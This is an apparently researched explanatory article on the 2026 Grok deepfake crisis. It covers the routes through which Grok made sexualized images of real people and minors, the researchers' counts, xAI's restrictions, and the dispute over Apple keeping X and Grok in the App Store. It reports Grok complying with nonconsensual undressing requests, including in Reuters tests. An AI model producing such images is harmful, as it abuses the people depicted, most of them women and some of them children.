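# Apple, X and Grok: the dispute over keeping the apps in the App Store during the 2026 deepfake crisis

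## What did Grok generate in January 2026, and through which apps?

Grok is a chatbot released in 2023 by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded. xAI added image generation in August 2024. In late December 2025 and the first weeks of January 2026, people used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people, most of them women, into sexualized images, and Grok's account on the social network X publicly posted millions of the results. Senators and campaign groups called on Apple to remove the X and Grok apps from the App Store. Apple did not comment publicly or remove either app, but a letter that came to light in April 2026 showed that it had privately rejected a Grok update. Several governments opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

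xAI had taken over X before the crisis began, so X and Grok had the same owner throughout. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which is why later lawsuits name SpaceX.

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person, including AI-generated ones, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children. Most countries outlaw it, including many AI-generated forms. An undressing app, which the press also calls a "nudify app", uses AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear nude or nearly nude. App Review is Apple's process for checking each app and update before it appears in the App Store, and also the team that does the checking.

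### Four routes to the image tools

The best-known way to generate images with Grok was through its account on X. A user tagged the account in a reply with a request, and it posted the picture publicly in the same thread. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the account between December 25 and January 1. Of these, 95.3 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image.

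X also rolled out an "Edit image" feature in late December, according to DW. Users could open it with a button on the desktop site or by pressing and holding any picture in the X app. Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* noted that edits made with this feature stayed out of the public feed unless the user chose to post them, which matters for every count below.

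Grok was also available outside X, through its own App Store app and a website that anyone could open. According to heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*, pictures from the website were not public by default, but Google had indexed some of them and they appeared in search results. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* found that the website did not check ages and that the app only asked new users to state theirs.

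Two of the four routes, the Grok account and the "Edit image" feature, were in the X app. The third was the Grok app, which had its own App Store listing, so Apple could remove or keep it independently of X. The fourth was the website, which needed no app.

Grok's output also depended on where people used it. Common Sense Media judged that the Grok account on X had weaker content rules than the Grok app and tolerated more abuse, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. But *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a January policy brief from AI Forensics, described sexual imagery from Grok Imagine, xAI's own image and video tool, as vastly more explicit than anything the account posted on X, with full nudity and sexual acts. The group examined two thousand user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The researchers suspected that some of the people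 shown were minors, and referred that material to French regulators. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces CSAM online, reported that people had used the Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

### From the first cases to the surge

Users were already getting Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie in May 2025. In August xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on the Grok website that allowed adult content, including full nudity. AI Forensics and TechSpot both give the August date, but the Bloomberg report in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) ties the mode to an update in early November. Also in August, a group of civil society organizations warned in a letter that xAI was one small step from a flood of nonconsensual deepfakes. In Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods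 X with sexualized photos* (2026), Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, recalled the warning that xAI's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized."

Requests to undress people increased through December, and then the volume jumped. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, dates the jump to December 29, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing on X. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, dates it to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The Grok account published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

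Undressing tools had existed for years, but mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels, and they took some effort or money to use. On X the tool was free, available under every photograph, and showed the result to the same audience as the original. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that she posted a picture of herself in a red dress with her cat on New Year's Eve and soon found altered versions circulating that showed her nearly naked. When she protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones. A 23-year-old student who spoke to Bloomberg reported altered pictures of herself to X and never got an answer. After she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

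### What each count measured

Bouchaud's report was the first large analysis. In addition to the 50,000 mentions, it covered 20,000 images that the Grok account generated for about 8,500 users from December 25 to January 1. Google's Gemini model classified each image, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the proportions for clothing and gender. About 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Public figures appeared in 6 percent of the images, which suggests most of those pictured were private individuals or minor influencers.

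The same report is the source of the often-repeated figure that 2 percent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That would be around 400 images, but that count includes young-looking people in any clothing, and a model estimated their ages. Bouchaud checked this subset by hand and found 30 images (0.15 percent of the 20,000) of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the children depicted looked younger than five.

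Reuters reporters reviewed the public requests sent to Grok during ten minutes at midday, US Eastern time, on January 2, and counted 102 attempts to have the chatbot put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, together a little over a quarter of the attempts. The sample is tiny, and most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, but it is one of the few counts that started with requests, so it includes refusals and failures as well as output.

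The most quoted hourly rate comes from Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes. Oh analyzed the images that the Grok account posted to X over 24 hours on January 5 and 6, and identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or undressing. Indicator mistakenly gives this as a daily figure. Oh also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images overall were sexualized. Bloomberg gave an hourly average of 79 new images for the five leading undressing websites. TechSpot and heise online both read this as the total for the five sites combined, which makes Grok's output about 85 times theirs. Bloomberg's sentence does not include the word "combined," however, and if 79 was the average for each site, the five together made about 395 an hour and Grok made about 17 times as many.

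The New York Times obtained the count of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It took 525,000 of the images from January 1 to 7 and used one AI model to identify those containing women and another to classify whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by eye. The paper conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized imagery of women.

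The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, though later accounts have repeated it less precisely. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the 11 days from December 29 through January 8, when Grok produced about 4.6 million images on X. The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images. An AI tool flagged 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualized, which scales up to 3,002,712. The tool had an F1 score of 95 percent, a measure that combines how often its flags were right with how many of the relevant images it caught. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of children, each of which a person had checked, and that scales up to 23,338. Because the second estimate is based on 101 cases, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

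CCDH's figure of three million counts images rather than people, since one person's photograph could yield dozens of edits and some of the images may have shown nobody real. CCDH did not collect the requests or the original pictures, and it said it could not tell how many images lacked consent or how many started from a picture that was already sexualized. Its definition was also broad. It included a photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and imagery of sexual fluids, so a consenting adult's beach picture or an invented woman in a bikini would count. The figure therefore can't serve as a count of NCII, although Bouchaud's finding about who tagged Grok under whose posts makes it likely that a large part of the total was NCII. The AI detection company Copyleaks tried to isolate nonconsensual images, and its conservative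 estimate for December 31, which Indicator reported, was about one a minute in the stream it observed, compared with 190 a minute in CCDH's figure for sexualized images of all kinds.

The big estimates are closer than they look when converted to daily rates. Oh's 6,700 an hour is about 161,000 a day, the Times's 1.8 million over nine days is 200,000 a day, and CCDH's three million over 11 days is about 273,000 a day. They differ partly because the Times counted only women and estimated conservatively, while CCDH counted everyone. Oh also measured a single day, while the others averaged over a surge with peaks.

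A third cause is probably that Oh's collection contained fewer images overall. If 85 percent of the images in Oh's 24 hours were sexualized, the collection held about 7,900 images an hour, or 190,000 a day, while the Times's data average nearly 490,000 a day. A stricter definition cannot explain the gap, because Oh had the highest share of sexualized images and the lowest daily total. Either Grok posted fewer images on January 5 than was usual that week, or Oh's method caught fewer of the posts. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

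These totals cover only images posted on X. They exclude images from the Grok app and website, as well as edits that users made on X but never posted. They therefore undercount Grok's total output by an unknown amount, and the missing part includes the most explicit material.

### What Musk and xAI said

Musk at first treated the matter as a joke. On January 2 he replied with laughing emojis to pictures of famous people, including himself, in bikinis. When Reuters asked xAI about sexualized images of children on the platform, the company replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

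X first responded officially on January 3, after nearly a week of complaints. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) summarized the response accurately in its headline. X's safety team wrote that it removed illegal content, including CSAM, and permanently suspended the accounts responsible. Musk added that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Neither statement promised any change to Grok. Both treated the chatbot as a tool and the user as the only author, even though the company's own account published the pictures.

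On January 14 Musk posted that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero" (Datta, 2026, *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s xAI*). He added that Grok made images only at users' request and would refuse to produce anything illegal. His denial covered only naked images, while most of the public evidence by then concerned children in swimwear or transparent clothing. CCDH's count could not have tested his claim because its researchers had taken steps to avoid viewing CSAM. The material from outside X is harder to reconcile with the claim, particularly the Internet Watch Foundation's finding and the images that AI Forensics sent to French regulators. Three Tennessee teenagers have since sued, alleging that Grok was used to make sexualized versions of their childhood photos.

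### What the restrictions closed and left open

xAI limited the tools in three steps, and at each step at least one route stayed open.

The first restriction came on January 9 (the Times gives January 8), when the Grok account began telling users who asked for a picture that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" (Nolan 2026, Fortune). Ars Technica found that the "Edit image" feature still worked for people who didn't pay. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted the same day that the Grok app was also still free. The number of images fell sharply, but paying subscribers could still have the account undress people in images it posted publicly. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22 percent of the account's images before the change and practically all of them afterwards.

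In the second step, on January 14, X's safety team announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers too. According to the AFP report in Channels TV (2026), X also said it would block users from creating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where such images are illegal, and that creating or editing any picture through the Grok account would remain a paid feature.

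AI Forensics found that the share of images from the Grok account on X showing minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10 percent by January 13 and 14. The announcement came too late to explain much of that drop, so xAI may have tightened its filters earlier without saying so, or the paywall may have changed who was making requests. The Times found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the Grok app and website still let users generate sexual content in private, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported the same about the app. Older images also remained on X, where 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15.

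Reuters then tested Grok under the new rules. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another from January 14 to 16 and again on January 27 and 28, according to The Independent. In many requests, they said that the person in the photo was vulnerable, had not consented or would feel humiliated. Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts (82 percent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in the second, according to TechStory. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined such requests. When Grok produced nothing, the cause was often unclear, and it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. None of the images showed full nudity or explicit sex acts. These were deliberate tests, so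 the percentages measure how Grok handled this kind of request, not how often ordinary users made one.

As a third step, xAI put Grok Imagine behind a subscription on both the Grok app and the website by March 19, more than two months after doing the same for replies on X.

| Route | After January 9 | After January 14 | After March 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | Paying subscribers only | Paying subscribers only; no edits of real people in revealing clothing | No further change |
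| "Edit image" on X | Open to all | Blocked for revealing images where these are illegal | No further change |
| Grok app | Open to all | Still generated sexual content | Paying subscribers only |
| Grok website | Open to all | Still generated sexual content | Paying subscribers only |

A paywall reduces the number of users and links each one to a payment record, but it does not change the kinds of images the model generates. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok was still generating banned content.

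## Who called on Apple to remove X and Grok, and on what grounds?

Calls for removal began about a week after the surge. On January 8, Caroline Haskins of Wired reported that Apple and Google still offered both apps, although some of the content appeared to break their stores' rules. John Gruber, a longtime writer on Apple, quoted the article that day in Daring Fireball's *Why Are Grok and X Still Available in App Stores?* (2026) and added that Apple would surely remove a new social network that carried such material. Three senators wrote to Apple and Google that evening, and a coalition of 28 organizations followed on January 14.

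These critics all wanted both apps removed, but for different reasons. The senators stressed Apple's claim that its store keeps people safe, the coalition stressed money, and several commentators stressed political fear. The best-known opponent of removal was Tim Sweeney, head of the video game company Epic Games, who had spent years fighting Apple in court over its control of iPhone apps.

### The senators' letter

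On Friday, January 9, Democratic senators Ron Wyden of Oregon, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico published a letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Google's, Sundar Pichai. They asked the companies to remove X and Grok from their app stores "until X’s policy violations are addressed," according to Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026). MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* reported that they also requested a written response by January 23.

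The senators argued that the images broke both stores' existing rules, including Apple's ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material," and that X could not claim ignorance. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, a press release from Ron Wyden's office, quotes their letter: "There can be no mistake about X's knowledge." According to the release, users had made images of women being sexually abused, hurt and even killed, and the Grok app had reportedly created more than 70 sexualized images of children since August. That figure is small compared with the estimates for X, but it was one of the few in the debate specific to the Grok app.

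According to CyberScoop's *Dems pressure Google, Apple to drop X app as international regulators turn*, the senators contrasted the two companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed ICEBlock and Red Dot after complaints from the Trump administration. Both apps were used to track immigration agents.

X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying subscribers within hours of the letter, according to *Senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from app stores*, an NBC News report. The letter may not have caused the change, since British and European regulators were also pressing X at the time. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that a ban on X was among the options. Wyden said the new limit only made some users "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images," in a statement to NBC News quoted in PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want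 Apple, Google to remove X and*.

Neither Apple nor Google answered in public. Both had ignored Wired's questions on January 8, and neither immediately replied to Reuters the next day. On January 29, six days after the senators' deadline, Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Berin Szóka of the think tank TechFreedom wrote on the legal site Lawfare that the app stores still hadn't responded. Their article, *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (2026), also gives the most careful account of the downsides of removal. Apple's side of the exchange with the senators became public only in April.

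### The safety defence and Epic v. Apple

The senators' main argument was that if Apple ignored X's conduct, it would undermine its claims "in public and in court" that the App Store is safer than letting people download apps directly. The senators, who vote on bills to increase competition among app stores, also made a mild threat by reminding Cook and Pichai that both companies had used this claim to oppose such bills and to answer accusations that they abused their market power through their payment systems.

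Gruber (2026) called this "a good pressure point" on January 11, because the companies had to either enforce the plain language of their rules on everyone or enforce it selectively, according to whim and the political climate. If they enforce it selectively, safety is a poor reason to let them decide which apps people can install.

The court claims come mainly from Epic's lawsuit. Apple's contract required developers to distribute iPhone apps only through the App Store, after Apple reviewed each one. They also had to use Apple's payment system, and Apple usually took a 30 percent commission. In 2020 Epic sent Apple an update to its game Fortnite with hidden code that, once activated, let players pay Epic directly. Apple approved the update without noticing the code. It removed Fortnite the day it found out, although about 115 million people had played the game on Apple's devices. Epic sued,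 asking the court to open the iPhone to other app stores and payment systems.

At the trial in May 2021, an Apple lawyer tried to get Steve Allison, who ran Epic's game store, to agree that it hosted "offensive and sexualized" material, according to Fortune (2021). The exchange concerned Itch.io, an independent game store that Epic distributed and that included adult games. The lawyer reasoned that if the court forced Apple to admit Epic's store, Itch.io and its games could follow. *Archive for May 10, 2021* (2021), a page from Michael Tsai's technology blog, includes the reply that iPhone users could already reach such content through Safari, Apple's web browser. According to Fortune, Apple raised the subject because making Epic's standards look loose would make Apple's stricter ones look legitimate and its fees easier to justify.

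The trial court rejected most of Epic's case, and a federal appeals court largely upheld that result in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), an opinion by Judge Milan Smith from which Judge Sidney Thomas partly dissented. Both courts used a test called the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The company that sues must show that a restriction substantially harms competition. Epic did so, partly by showing that Apple had set its commission without regard to competitors and earned an operating margin of 75 percent on App Store transactions.
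2. The defendant must then show that the restriction also helps competition. Apple argued that reviewing every app improved security and privacy, which attracted customers and set the iPhone apart from its rivals. The courts accepted this.
3. The company that sues can still win by proposing a substantially less restrictive method that works virtually as well at no significantly greater cost. Epic proposed the system on Apple's Mac computers, where people can install apps from anywhere and Apple scans for malware if the developer agrees. The courts found that Epic had not shown this would protect users as well, largely because it included no human review.

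The appeals court said that human reviewers check that an app matches its marketing description, question unreasonable requests for data, such as health records for a tic-tac-toe game, and sometimes catch new kinds of malware.

The senators were right that safety was central to Apple's defence. Apple had also told a judge that its control kept offensive sexual content off the iPhone. That claim is hard to reconcile with its offering, five years later, an app that made such content from real people's photographs. But the courts accepted a narrower claim, about security and privacy for the phone's user. Most of Grok's victims were other people, who might never have installed either app or owned an iPhone. Keeping X and Grok in the store therefore damaged Apple's public case for its control more than the legal findings in its favour.

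DiResta and Szóka also raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might use the same promises to allege that Apple and Google had misled customers by saying they required apps to moderate such material.

The safety argument also applied more strongly to Apple than to Google. The appeals court contrasted the closed iPhone with phones running Google's Android, whose owners could choose among several app stores. Google defended its Play Store as the safer choice, but it had less exclusive control to justify.

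### The coalition and the charge of profiting from abuse

UltraViolet, an American gender-justice group, published letters to Apple and Google on January 14 as part of a campaign called "Get Grok Gone." Signatories of UltraViolet's letter to Cook, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026), included the National Organization for Women, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology. MoveOn, a progressive campaign group, and #TeslaTakedown, a protest movement against Musk's car company, also signed.

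The coalition wanted both apps removed because Grok was available through both. It called the images a criminal offense and a breach of Apple's guidelines, and accused Apple of profiting from them. It said X's decision to charge for Grok's replies "does nothing but monetize abusive NCII." The coalition estimated that X had at least a million paying subscribers, so the paywall would probably do little to reduce the number of images.

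That prediction was too pessimistic, since the number of images on X had already fallen sharply. But the coalition was right that the Grok app remained open to people who didn't pay.

The letter did not explain how Apple made money from the abuse or estimate how much. The most likely source is Apple's commission on subscriptions bought in the iPhone app. Once subscriptions included image generation, Apple could earn money from people who subscribed to generate undressed images of others. CyberScoop cited a TechCrunch analysis that used X's reported revenue from in-app purchases to suggest that X could have between 1.3 million and 3.7 million paying users. No published figure shows how many subscribed for this purpose, so the accusation is plausible, but it is unknown whether Apple earned more than a trivial amount.

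Some of the coalition's evidence was weak. The coalition quoted an "admission" in which Grok apologized for making a sexualized picture of two girls on December 28. A chatbot produces an apology like any other text, in response to a prompt, so the apology cannot establish what happened. The researchers' hand-checked samples are much better evidence.

UltraViolet's press release of the same day, *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations*, shows that supporters viewed removal differently. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called removing both apps "an absolutely necessary step." Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay said Apple and Google should remove the apps if Grok couldn't be made safe. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center saw the stores as a last resort that had to act because Grok's owners had refused. Azaleea Carlea of the Women's Legal Defense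 and Education Fund wanted removal together with a new law, the DEFIANCE Act, that would let victims sue the people who create such images.

### Fear, app rankings and Apple's silence

The harshest criticism came from journalists who cover Apple. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge had thought X's removal was inevitable. When Apple didn't remove it, she published "Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai Are Cowards," which called the two men spineless and "terrified of Elon Musk." Lopatto, who had sat through the Epic trial, used Apple's own phrase, "offensive and sexualized," to criticize the company. She also asked how Apple could defend removing ICEBlock while distributing an app that had produced an undressed image of Renee Nicole Good, a mother whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis.

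Gruber shared her anger but disagreed about whom Cook and Pichai feared. In Daring Fireball's *‘Fuck You, Make Me’ Without Saying the Words*, he argued that they feared President Trump, Musk's ally, and had good reason to. A president willing to use the full power of the office could do both companies enormous damage, so Gruber thought they would be foolish to seek open conflict. But he didn't think they had to obey. He thought Apple could remove the apps under its published rules, explain why, and leave Musk and Trump to defend the images in public and in court.

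Gruber's model was Disney, which had resisted Trump's demand that it fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The precedent is less encouraging than Gruber made it sound, because Disney's network ABC first took Kimmel off the air for several days. Gruber also assumed that any retaliation would end up in court, where clear rules would help Apple, but a president as powerful as the one he described has other ways to hurt a company. Neither Gruber nor Lopatto had inside information about Apple's reasons, and both inferred fear from the lack of visible action.

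In Six Colors' *Apple cowardly still has not pulled X and Grok from the App*, Dan Moren noted that X ranked first in the App Store's News category and Grok was the third most popular free app. He had seen no public statement from Apple or Cook, and he suspected that the company hoped the controversy would pass. He wrote that even a late removal would raise the question of what had taken so long.

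Molla, in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*, reported for Sherwood News that during the scandal Grok had risen from 44th in Apple's store the day after Christmas to fourth, and from 62nd to 13th in Google's. Rankings don't show why people download an app, and some of the new users may just have been curious about the news. Still, the charts were promoting Grok for free while senators were asking Apple to remove it. On January 11, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) therefore suggested that if Apple and Google weren't ready to ban X, they could at least stop recommending it to new users through these lists. This milder remedy would have kept the app available to everyone who looked for it, whereas the other critics had offered Apple no option short of full removal.

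Moren also doubted that customers could force Apple to act. He argued that too few would leave over this to affect its profits, and that those who did would mostly have to switch to Google, which was behaving the same way. He concluded that only government regulation could compel either company, and he did not expect it from the Trump administration, which had employed Musk.

Nick Heer had similarly argued in Pixel Envy's *Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai Are Cowards*, a post that borrowed Lopatto's headline, that Apple and Google should not carry the company's apps while it remained a "mass-scale abuse generator." But he also thought it a bad idea to rely on private corporations to do the work of regulators and the police. The best excuse he could imagine for Apple, which he called terrible, was legal caution. xAI was already suing Apple for allegedly favoring ChatGPT in the App Store, and removing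 Grok might have looked like an attack on a competitor. Heer's position is consistent, since a company can have a duty to stop distributing something even when the state should have dealt with it first. But removing the apps would not have fixed the underlying problem of weak public enforcement.

### The case against removal

Sweeney responded to the senators on January 9 in posts on X, quoted in PC Gamer's *Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney argues banning Twitter over its ability to*. He called their letter another reason to have open platforms, where politicians could not press "gatekeepers to censor all of their political opponents." He wrote that all major AI systems had gone off the rails at some point, and that all the major companies made their best efforts to prevent it. He called singling out the one that belonged to a political opponent "basic crony capitalism." After critics accused him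 of defending the images, he called the content disgusting and restated his objection. According to Aftermath's *Now More Than Ever, It Is Imperative That Tim Sweeney Log Off* (2026), he said a government official was pressing Apple and Google to cut off 500 million users because of what a small number had done.

Sweeney had an obvious interest in weakening Apple's control, but he had held his view since at least 2015. According to the appeals court, he emailed Apple's leaders that year that it didn't seem tenable for the company to be "the sole arbiter of expression and commerce" on its devices. The argument is serious because when a single company decides which apps a phone can install, anyone who wants an app removed needs to persuade or frighten only that company. An official can do so without passing a law, proving anything in court or giving the developer a hearing.

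The senators' own comparison with ICEBlock supports this worry. They complained that Apple had removed that app on the administration's word alone, although the app neither made nor hosted anything illegal. If Apple gives way to whichever politicians press hardest, Republicans could use a precedent that Democrats set against X to get the next app like ICEBlock removed. Pressure on Apple would achieve much less on an open platform, because people could get the app elsewhere.

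Much of the response to Sweeney was about his own record. PC Gamer pointed out that Epic's store had banned the art game *Horses* in December, and Aftermath quoted the newsletter writer Nathan Brown, who said Sweeney had cut off tens of millions of his own players to fight Apple's fees. Sweeney may apply his principle unevenly, but that doesn't refute the principle.

Sweeney's factual claim about AI companies is easier to answer. Grok's rivals declined similar requests when Reuters tested them. DiResta and Szóka recalled that Google switched off its Gemini model's image generation after it produced historically absurd pictures, and kept it off until the problem was fixed. xAI kept the feature running and charged for it. Sweeney was probably right that only a small share of X's users had made the images, but they used a tool that X supplied.

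The charge that politics played a part has some support, since the signatories included MoveOn and #TeslaTakedown, and three Democrats were behind the first letter. But that doesn't explain why child-safety groups were involved, or why the governments of Indonesia and Malaysia, which have no stake in American party politics, blocked Grok. The senators also asked Apple to apply rules it had already published, which is a more limited use of power than inventing new rules to target an opponent.

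Musk described calls to restrict Grok as an attempt to "suppress free speech." DiResta and Szóka, who were sharply critical of him, separated three claims that people often blur when they use the word "censorship": that someone is suppressing speech, that this is illegal, and that it offends the values behind free speech. If Apple removed an app, it would certainly restrict some speech, but it would not violate the First Amendment, which limits the government and not private companies. The senators' involvement complicates this slightly because they are part of the government, but they made only a request in their letter and attached no penalty.

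On the third claim, DiResta and Szóka thought the stores might have a good reason to hesitate, because both apps had many lawful and expressive uses and a ban would affect all of them. Removing X would have done much more harm than removing the Grok app, because X is a social network where people follow news and politics, while Grok's users could turn to other chatbots. Moren complained that X was first in the News category, which illustrates how many people its removal would have affected. The senators and the coalition demanded the removal of both apps without weighing the two cases separately.

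DiResta and Szóka also noted that X could easily have returned to the stores by suspending image editing until it had fixed the problem. The senators wanted the apps removed only until X dealt with the violations, so Musk would have determined how long any ban lasted and, largely, how much it harmed other users.

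## Did X and Grok break the App Store rules in force in January 2026?

Critics who wanted the apps removed argued that Apple's published rules already banned what X and Grok were doing. The edition of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) that applied in January 2026 dates from November 13, 2025. Both apps broke some of its rules, but two that critics cited, on pornography and on services used "primarily" to objectify people, fit X poorly.

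The guidelines are looser than a legal code. Apple reserves the right to reject anything it believes is "over the line," and describes that line with a Supreme Court justice's words, "I'll know it when I see it." It also hopes that approvals and rejections will "remain consistent across the board." Because the wording is so open, Apple's past decisions matter as much as the text.

### Offensive, sexual and violent content

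Guideline 1.1, which the senators relied on, is the easiest rule to apply. It bars content that is offensive, upsetting, "in exceptionally poor taste" or "just plain creepy." A picture edited to show a stranger in her underwear is creepy in any ordinary sense of the word, even if it is legal and shows no nudity. The rule covered both apps, because X users could see such pictures in public threads and Grok app users could make them in private.

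Guideline 1.1 is so broad that if a single creepy picture were enough to break it, Apple would have to remove every large social network, since they all carry some offensive posts. X's case was different because the company's own account had published millions of such pictures in under two weeks.

Guideline 1.1.4 is narrower. It bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material," which Apple defines as "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" meant to arouse. Most of the sexualized images researchers counted on X showed people in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothing. Such images can humiliate someone without meeting Apple's definition, so 1.1.4 covered only a small part of what the Grok account posted.

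The Grok app was a much clearer case, because its Grok Imagine tool produced full nudity and sexual acts. The nudity was intentional. According to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, former xAI project lead Mati Roy boasted in a since-deleted post that Grok Imagine had "a spicy mode that can do nudity."

The same question had come up about Grok in July 2025, when xAI added animated companions to the app. One of them, Ani, was an anime character instructed to act like the user's jealous girlfriend. The journalist Casey Newton found that Ani would describe virtual sex, while the App Store listed Grok as suitable for 12-year-olds. 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* compared that behavior with guideline 1.1.4.

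The senators also described images on X of women being hurt and killed. Guideline 1.1.2 fits these images better than 1.1.4 does because it bans "realistic portrayals" of people being killed, tortured or abused, whether or not the material is sexual.

### Whether Grok's images were user-generated content

Guideline 1.2 applies to social networks and other apps with user-generated content. They must have:

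- a way to filter objectionable material before it appears
- a way to report offensive content, with timely responses
- a way to block abusive users
- published contact information

Apple does not define "user-generated," and Grok's images did not come from users alone. A user wrote the request, the photograph often belonged to somebody else, xAI's model made the new picture and, on X, the company's account posted it. UltraViolet and its coalition said the guidelines covered apps that "host or generate" forbidden material, but Apple's text refers to content that apps "include." Apple seems to have had posts and uploads in mind.

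Musk and X treated the user as the only author of Grok's images. If they were right, guideline 1.2 applied in full and X fell short of it. The filter failed whenever the Grok account published an image that undressed a real person. The reporting system failed at least some victims, such as the student who told Bloomberg that X never answered her report.

If the pictures were instead the company's own content, X was in a worse position. Apple makes developers responsible for "everything in your app," and 1.1 would apply to material that X itself had made and published. X would also lose an exception in 1.2 that lets apps show "incidental" adult content from a web service if they hide it until the user turns it on through the website. That exception probably helps explain how X, which allows pornography, had stayed in the store, but it would not cover pictures that appeared in open reply threads.

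Guideline 4.7 may fit the Grok app better than 1.2, because the app's output was private by default. It covers chatbots and other software that an app offers but that is not part of the installed program. Developers must make sure that this software follows all the guidelines, and they must provide filtering, reporting and blocking much as 1.2 requires. The rule also covers mini games and emulators, and Apple may have written it mainly for apps that host other people's software, so it is uncertain whether it applies to xAI's own chatbot. But xAI had a duty to filter under either guideline, so the dispute about authorship affects only which rule the apps broke.

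### What "primarily" covers

Guideline 1.2 is harshest on apps that "end up being used primarily for" pornography, bullying, threats or "objectification of real people," such as "hot-or-not" voting, in which users rate strangers' looks. These apps "do not belong on the App Store," and Apple may remove them without notice.

The coalition cited this clause along with Genevieve Oh's estimate that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. That figure is a share of Grok's images, not of everything people do on X. Probably only a small share of X's users made such images.

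The clause could be read to cover the Grok account alone, which would help the critics, but that reading is strained. The clause refers to "user-generated content or services," and the account could count as a service inside X. Most estimates put the sexualized share of the account's images at around half or more. But the clause is about whether an app belongs in the store, and its example of voting on strangers' looks suggests an app built around one activity rather than one feature of a general-purpose network.

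The Grok app is harder to judge because people also used it to ask questions and write text, and no published count shows how they divided their time. The conversations AI Forensics examined were mostly sexual, but they do not establish what most of the app's users were doing. xAI could not have defended itself by pointing to Grok's intended purpose, because the words "end up being used" make actual use decisive.

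Google's rules had no such gap. By May 2024, Google's *Let's build the world's most trusted source for apps and games* banned apps that "claim to undress people" and, separately, non-consensual sexual content made with deepfake technology. The deepfake ban directly described Grok's output, whatever else the app did. Apple revised its own clause on February 6, 2026. According to MacTech's *Apple updates its App Review Guidelines with expanded list of apps* (2026), Apple added "random or anonymous chat" to the list of unwelcome uses. The revised clause kept the word "primarily" and added nothing about AI-generated images.

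### The duty to obey local law

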